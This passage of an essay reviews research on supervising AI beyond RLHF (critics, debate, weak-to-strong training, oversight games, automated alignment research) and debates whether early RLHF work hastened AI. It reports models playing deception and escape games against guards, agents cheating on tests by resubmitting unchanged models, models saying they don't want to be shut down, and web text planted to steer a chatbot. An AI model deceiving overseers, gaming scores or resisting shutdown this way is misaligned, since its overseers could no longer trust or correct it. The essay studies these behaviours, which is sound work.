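The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second person disagreed that strongly with the rating only 6% of the time. The figures may not be quite comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest that ordinary RLHF data contained many errors that AI help could remove.

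CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

None of this shows that the critic's help produces better models. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would be to train one coding model on ratings made with that help and another on ordinary ratings, then compare the two. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They noted that it might not, because critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

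Leike described a closer test in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People judged whether a program was correct without running it, with or without the critic's help. They did slightly better with the critic on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Critics clearly help people list flaws, but it is much less clear that they help people reach the right verdict, which is what RLHF trains on.

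In the same talk, Leike described an experiment that did train the model whose work people were judging. One model tried to solve school maths problems, another tried to pass off wrong solutions as right, and a small third model learned to tell the difference. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at judging its solutions. But the more readable model did much worse at maths than it could have, and the training required problems with known answers.

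### Debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

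| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human result is impressive, because Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the whole story to score at least 89%.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This made the AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. A single adviser who gets better at winning approval is more likely to mislead the judge when wrong. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018. But Khan and colleagues only prompted existing chat models and selected among their outputs, which puts much less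 pressure on the judge than using reinforcement learning to train the debaters to win.

The judges' main disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

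This is a serious limitation for supervising superhuman systems, because an overseer might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Verified quotations don't help much with that. The experiments show that debate can be useful for getting hidden facts to a judge, but they give much weaker evidence that it can make up for the judge's lack of ability.

Ordinary users get less help than this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

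### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Critiques and debate try to improve the judgements. Another approach accepts that the judgements will be poor and tries to get a capable model to do better than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the OpenAI experiments in which small models supervised larger ones, the ones Leike later cited as evidence that RLHF would not scale. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

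$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

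On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On reward modelling for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. This raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80%, but none of their methods worked in every setting, and they were still far from closing the gap on reward modelling.

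Large students were less likely than small ones to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But when the gap between the two models was wide, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to imitate the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, finding that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and that a strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels.

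Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the comparison with people might be too optimistic. Their large models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people think, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

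### When the gap grows

Christiano and Leike both hoped to work in stages, with trusted models helping to supervise slightly stronger ones, which would then help with the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a chain like this would hold. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. A guard with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

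$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The chain works only if every guard wins. Adding models in between makes each step easier but adds another chance to fail, so it helps only up to a point. Suppose the final opponent is 500 points more capable than the first guard, the guard's role is worth 200 points, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In a single step, the guard is effectively 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one model in between, each guard is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so both win 18% of the time. With two models in between, each guard is 33 points ahead and wins 55% of the time, but all three win only 16% of the time.

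Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, on which a 400-point lead means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They estimated that with a gap of that size, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% in spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

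The estimates are rough because the models were pretending to escape, the sabotage in the code was often obvious to people, and the debaters had no opportunity to collude against the judge. But even if the true figures were several times better, no one should rely on such a chain as the only protection against a dangerous system. The differences between the games are more useful than the estimates. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters became no better at fooling them, which is a reason to prefer debate to simple inspection.

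### Automated alignment research

OpenAI's plans depended on AI systems doing most of the research into aligning their successors. Leike told Filan that he divided this work into two kinds. One was implementing and running experiments, which he expected AI to become good at anyway because it resembles ordinary machine learning. The other was deciding what to investigate, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He wanted his team to work out how to automate that part.

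Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on weak supervision. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 94% in maths and 47% in coding. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

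In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (Anthropic also released the report under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including flattery, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent chose a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the model's score on three to five public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

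For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and report the best, while the researchers submitted theirs without seeing any scores. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and take the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

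Their last experiment is a small version of what OpenAI proposed in 2022. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 put together about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

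That is a striking result for so little data, but it should be discounted somewhat. The agent had been optimising for the same test that produced the score, an automated audit called Petri that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger system. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

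These agents also all had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Many of the important tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate, co-wrote the paper. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, and chose faults with public tests partly because such work is safer to automate.

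The tests can miss important faults too. After examining cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. An agent that improves test scores can't be expected to fix faults the tests don't measure.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. This is fairly harmless when the test is fixed and a monitor reads the agents' reasoning, but cheating would be much harder to catch in research that people can only judge by reading it.

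### The Superalignment team and the models people use

OpenAI's Superalignment team was the main organised attempt to get beyond RLHF, and it was supposed to reach its goal by mid-2027. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. The team had produced the weak-supervision experiments and CriticGPT, though the CriticGPT paper came out after the team was dissolved.

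The end of the team is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but the research continued elsewhere as some of the people moved. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, for example, worked on weak supervision at OpenAI in 2023 and co-wrote the August 2026 paper at Anthropic.

In research, developers seem to have taken the next step after RLHF, towards better ways of supervising AI, and it partly works. People judge better with AI help in several experiments, and agents can now do useful alignment research when someone gives them a reliable score. But this is a poor description of how companies train the models that people use.

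None of the papers on critiques or debate reports a released model trained on the improved judgements. Anthropic tested an automated researcher's method on its production system once, in April 2026, and found no significant benefit. The released Opus 4.8 went through Anthropic's own alignment training, and the agent's 2,400 examples were used in an experiment on an earlier version. Companies disclose little about their training, so some may already give their raters AI help.

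Developers have moved beyond the simplest form of RLHF, which relies on unaided human feedback. They already use models as judges, as in Constitutional AI, and as monitors. But these systems mostly replace the human judge, whereas the 2018 proposals from RLHF's inventors were meant to help a person judge harder work.

### How much of this needed early RLHF

CriticGPT depended on RLHF most directly. McAleese and colleagues trained it with the same procedure as ChatGPT, starting from the same model and drawing almost all their examples from OpenAI's RLHF data. They estimated that without the training on critiques, a model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many hidden bugs as CriticGPT. If developers quadruple that compute every year, the training saved about two and a half years. This is a rough extrapolation for the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

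The other experiments needed RLHF less. The debates used chat models that RLHF had made better at following instructions, though imitating good examples might have been enough for that. Burns and colleagues started from models with no such training, and only one of their three sets of tasks used ChatGPT's preference data. The 2022 critic learned only by imitation. In the August 2026 work, the agents relied heavily on methods derived from RLHF to address some faults. For power seeking, 95% of their methods trained models on preferences, mostly with Direct Preference Optimization.

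Even experiments that needed RLHF may not have needed it as early as 2017. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work, which fits Christiano's admission that he had expected debate to work on much smaller models. An earlier start on RLHF could not have produced useful critics much before models reached that size. If RLHF had arrived two or three years later, the 2022 critiques and most of the work on weak supervision could probably still have happened about when they did, but CriticGPT would have come later.

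The early work also gave researchers useful experience. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Jan Leike worked on both InstructGPT and the 2022 critiques, and by then they had years of practice in getting careful judgements from contractors. This probably saved time, but nobody has measured how much. A reasonable guess is that early RLHF research brought the experiments with human raters forward by a year or two and made little difference to the rest of the work.

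## Whether early RLHF research did more harm than good

Early RLHF research may have given safety researchers a head start on experiments with human raters, but it may have given companies one too. Critics within AI safety complain that it sped up AI development by making AI more profitable, that it hid problems without fixing them, and that companies used it in products instead of building on it to reach stronger methods. The researchers' good intentions don't answer any of these complaints. Christiano's January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, responds to several of them, and commenters went on to argue about how much money and time were at stake.

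### Faster progress toward dangerous systems

People pay more for a model that does what they ask. The revenue attracts investment, which developers spend on more capable models. They then reach dangerous systems sooner, with less time to work out how to control them.

Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time. He thought imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but by then plenty of people would have had a commercial reason to develop it. He also thought safety research does little to speed up AI overall, because few people do it and they aren't trying to make AI progress faster.

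He doubted that such a delay would help much anyway. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. This might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but the existing taxes would do more damage than if the code were improved.

Christiano also thought a delay could create an overhang. While models are awkward to use, people underestimate their abilities and spend less on them. When someone makes the models easy to use, investors notice what they have missed, and progress becomes faster and more abrupt. He would therefore prefer a world in which training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. If companies could raise at most $100 billion for a single training run, they could quickly scale up tenfold from $10 billion, but a hundredfold from $1 billion. He expects most useful safety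 work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, and a jump past that stage would leave less time for it. He thought effects like this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

This requires the late spenders to catch up almost completely. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the late spenders might never recover all the lost time. One reader also asked whether it would be better for people to agree not to rush.

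### Habryka's $10 billion

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" to read that RLHF barely mattered commercially. He thought RLHF was more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with most of it. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would make it about $15 billion, when UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

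Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". He argued that if other causes, such as the invention of transformers, the existence of OpenAI and the choices of Google's leaders, each got that much credit, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. He later conceded, in Habryka's favour, that for independent causes you add the variances rather than the typical effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$.

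Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought it might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of this, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

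Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of AI investment than Habryka's. On Habryka's definition, he was "probably happy to agree", because $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. They still disagreed about how much time the money saved.

A few percent more investment saves little time when investment is growing fast. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2% increase puts it about 10 days ahead of where it would have been, and a 5% increase about 26 days ahead. Progress probably speeds up by less than that, since extra spending has diminishing returns. Christiano guessed that the extra money sped up progress by one to two weeks, or less than a week if it came in a single year. Taking everything into account, he estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

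Much of this gap comes from Habryka's view that the extra money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does. He guessed this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which raises the average further.

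These are estimates for ChatGPT, and two more assumptions separate them from an estimate for early RLHF research.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner will AGI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF? | Little, since training on good example dialogues would have done about as well | At least half |
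| Would others have developed RLHF anyway? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful without the safety researchers |

By Habryka's figures, RLHF brought AGI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. His guess covers his early work on training language models as well as RLHF. He thought this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10.

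Another reader thought Habryka's total was inflated. If a large technology company invested $50 billion in AI, with $600,000 of capital for every $300,000 salary, it would need about 55,000 people. Such companies employ only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. The reader guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, equal to about three months of growth if investment doubles every year. But Christiano accepted the $10 billion only because Habryka's total was so large, and he would probably have rejected it again if the total had been smaller.

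Estimates in weeks also leave out some of Habryka's main worries. He feared that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and that regulation would be much harder with both committed to AI. A reader replied that large companies often favour rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Christiano thought it reasonable to call ChatGPT's release a "really destructive decision", and wondered whether new entrants mattered more than the change in timing.

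### Could ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano's low estimate depends on the assumption that ChatGPT would have been about as successful without RLHF. He compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning, with text-davinci-003, which used RLHF and came out a few days before ChatGPT. He had seen side-by-side tests in which the difference was real but modest.

Other users disagreed about which release brought the big improvement. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, thought it was 002. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better.

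Both 002 and 003 depended on human ratings, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without human feedback. According to OpenAI's index of its models, which several readers cited, 002 learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, while 003 learned by reinforcement learning against a reward model. One reader counted 002's training as a type of reinforcement learning too. The modest difference between the models suggests that the reinforcement learning step in 003 added little. However, OpenAI warned that even models trained by the same method might have used different data, so the training method may not have been the only difference.

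Christiano had other explanations for ChatGPT's success. It was built for conversation with ordinary users, whereas the earlier models were mainly for developers. Far more people could easily try it, and most of them hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. These explanations could all be true even if RLHF also made a large difference.

In February 2023, Habryka offered Bing's chatbot Sydney as new evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. If that was right, Habryka reasoned, Sydney was an example of what a company could achieve with the next best method, and he considered the result commercially unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it, and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training instead, Sydney would keep making far worse mistakes than ChatGPT.

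Sydney would be a poor test even if Gwern's guess was right. One participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it often repeated itself. Neither 002 nor an early version of Google's LaMDA had that problem, although both lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer its answers by planting text there. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing was running on GPT-4, but that doesn't show how Microsoft or OpenAI had fine-tuned the model.

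Another reader offered a guess that fits both comparisons. RLHF might improve good answers only a little but prevent many bad ones, and companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how badly it can behave. Ordinary tests of quality would then show a small difference between 002 and 003, even if RLHF was what made a public release acceptable. Hinton's 2026 remark that RLHF made the release of chatbots possible supports this guess, though it is an opinion, not a measurement. Christiano probably underestimated RLHF's commercial importance, but neither comparison is good enough to support Habryka's figure of at least half.

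### If RLHF was coming anyway

A commenter argued to Christiano that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that it did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have.

Christiano rejected both conclusions. He argued that doing something earlier or differently has effects even if it was bound to happen, and he thinks most science and engineering has its effects mainly in this way. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would make no difference either, because someone would have done it for other purposes. And if RLHF did depend on early safety research, the harm would still have to be compared with the benefits. He pointed out that most things, including LessWrong, have some negative effects.

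Christiano's answer avoids the dilemma, but it makes his low estimate of the harm harder to defend. If an earlier start on RLHF helped research, it could have helped products too. He argues that his team did the work before it had much commercial value, and that companies would have done it later, when it mattered. This is convincing for the Atari experiments but less so for language models, because OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model about a year after he left, and the project had grown out of his own team. Still, a chatbot that people would pay for needed larger models, just as debate and critiques did, so companies also had little use for much of the head start until the models improved.

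How long RLHF would have taken without the early research depends on who else would have done it. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have done "this or something else equally good". In the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the host also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation and describes him as an author of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for text-davinci-003. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

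Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams that did not come out of OpenAI's. Anthropic had an RLHF team by April 2022, when *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described using the method on language models. But Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both that paper and the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots. DeepMind also trained a dialogue agent on human judgements in 2022, but the paper's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. These examples show that RLHF was spreading before ChatGPT, but not that anyone would have developed it as soon without the original group.

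At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had a first version of Claude just before ChatGPT came out. The company delayed releasing it by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it didn't want to start a race. Even without ChatGPT, a public chatbot was probably months away at most, unless every company with one had held back. Amodei believed the delay had real commercial consequences for Anthropic, which also suggests that being first was valuable.

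### Hidden problems

Critics also worry that removing a model's visible faults makes the rest harder to study and gives people a false sense of security. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF or with a deliberately weak overseer. He also doubted that visible faults would have forced companies to look for deeper solutions, since companies could fix most of these faults with other superficial methods or turn to RLHF later, as it became easier to use. He thought the critics were "unreasonably optimistic" about how often shallow problems lead people to deep fixes.

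In 2023, RLHF was not hiding models' faults very well. Casper and colleagues listed released models that had revealed private information, made things up, favoured particular political views and said they didn't want to be shut down. Users also found ways around the models' restrictions. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the research on shutdown had found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Researchers could discover this because they had both kinds of model to compare, as Christiano had said they would.

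But outsiders often have access only to the finished model, so they can't always make the comparison. Even a company with every version of a model may not know what to look for. Anthropic's pre-release audits in 2026 missed serious misbehaviour, although nobody has shown that RLHF concealed it.

Other critics thought RLHF made the models themselves more dangerous than imitation would. Christiano agreed that a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward, whereas one that imitates people won't deliberately do things they wouldn't do. But he thought the fair comparison was between equally useful models, and he suspected that these would differ little in safety. He said the question was complicated and needed experiments.

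Some critics would have preferred to keep language models as pure predictors of text, without training them to pursue rewards. Christiano thought it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on them. If this had special dangers, he wanted people to understand them rather than hope that nobody would try it.

### Capabilities capture

The announcement of the 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* contrasts "capabilities capture" with using RLHF as a "stepping stone" to more robust alignment methods. The objection, which takes Christiano's purpose for RLHF seriously, is that the industry used the method for something else.

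Christiano's post came out six months earlier, so it doesn't address the term, but it contains a partial reply. He thought the alternative was a community of alignment researchers who avoid any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps do no engineering at all. They would be badly prepared to put any alignment method into practice. He also believed RLHF had already helped people work on harder problems.

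The history of released models supports the complaint better than the history of research does. OpenAI had RLHF in its products by 2022, while critique and debate methods remained mostly in research papers. But this counts against the early research only if, without it, companies would have put more effort into better oversight. They might easily have relied on imitation and automatic rewards instead, and Cotra thought training on automatic rewards alone would be worse. The complaint applies more strongly to what companies chose to fund after 2021 than to the experiments of 2017.

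### Later views from people who did the work

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in late 2024, Amodei recalled the period at OpenAI that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that they weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of. If so, the complaint about speed also applies to GPT-3, since RLHF research helped to motivate it as well as making its successors easier to sell.

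This could matter more than ChatGPT did. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. In 2023 Christiano also thought the main argument that he and his colleagues had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". But that work is hard to separate from RLHF if researchers wanted larger models partly so that they could use RLHF.

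But Amodei's remark was casual and came years after the events. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, immediately added a different reason: the safety team wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take the team and its concerns seriously. Other people had reasons to build larger models too. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers invented the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pretraining language models had nothing to do with alignment. Something like GPT-3 would almost certainly have appeared without RLHF, but perhaps not as early as 2020.

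Long after publishing his post, Christiano added a note saying that he still thought RLHF was "great", but believed people overestimated how much it changed models' behaviour compared with the training that companies would otherwise have used. In 2026 he doubted whether RLHF would keep working on more capable systems, but that doesn't imply that he regretted the early research. His estimate of a few days is still a personal guess. It would be much too low if the wish to use RLHF brought GPT-3 forward by even a few months and other companies increased their spending in response.
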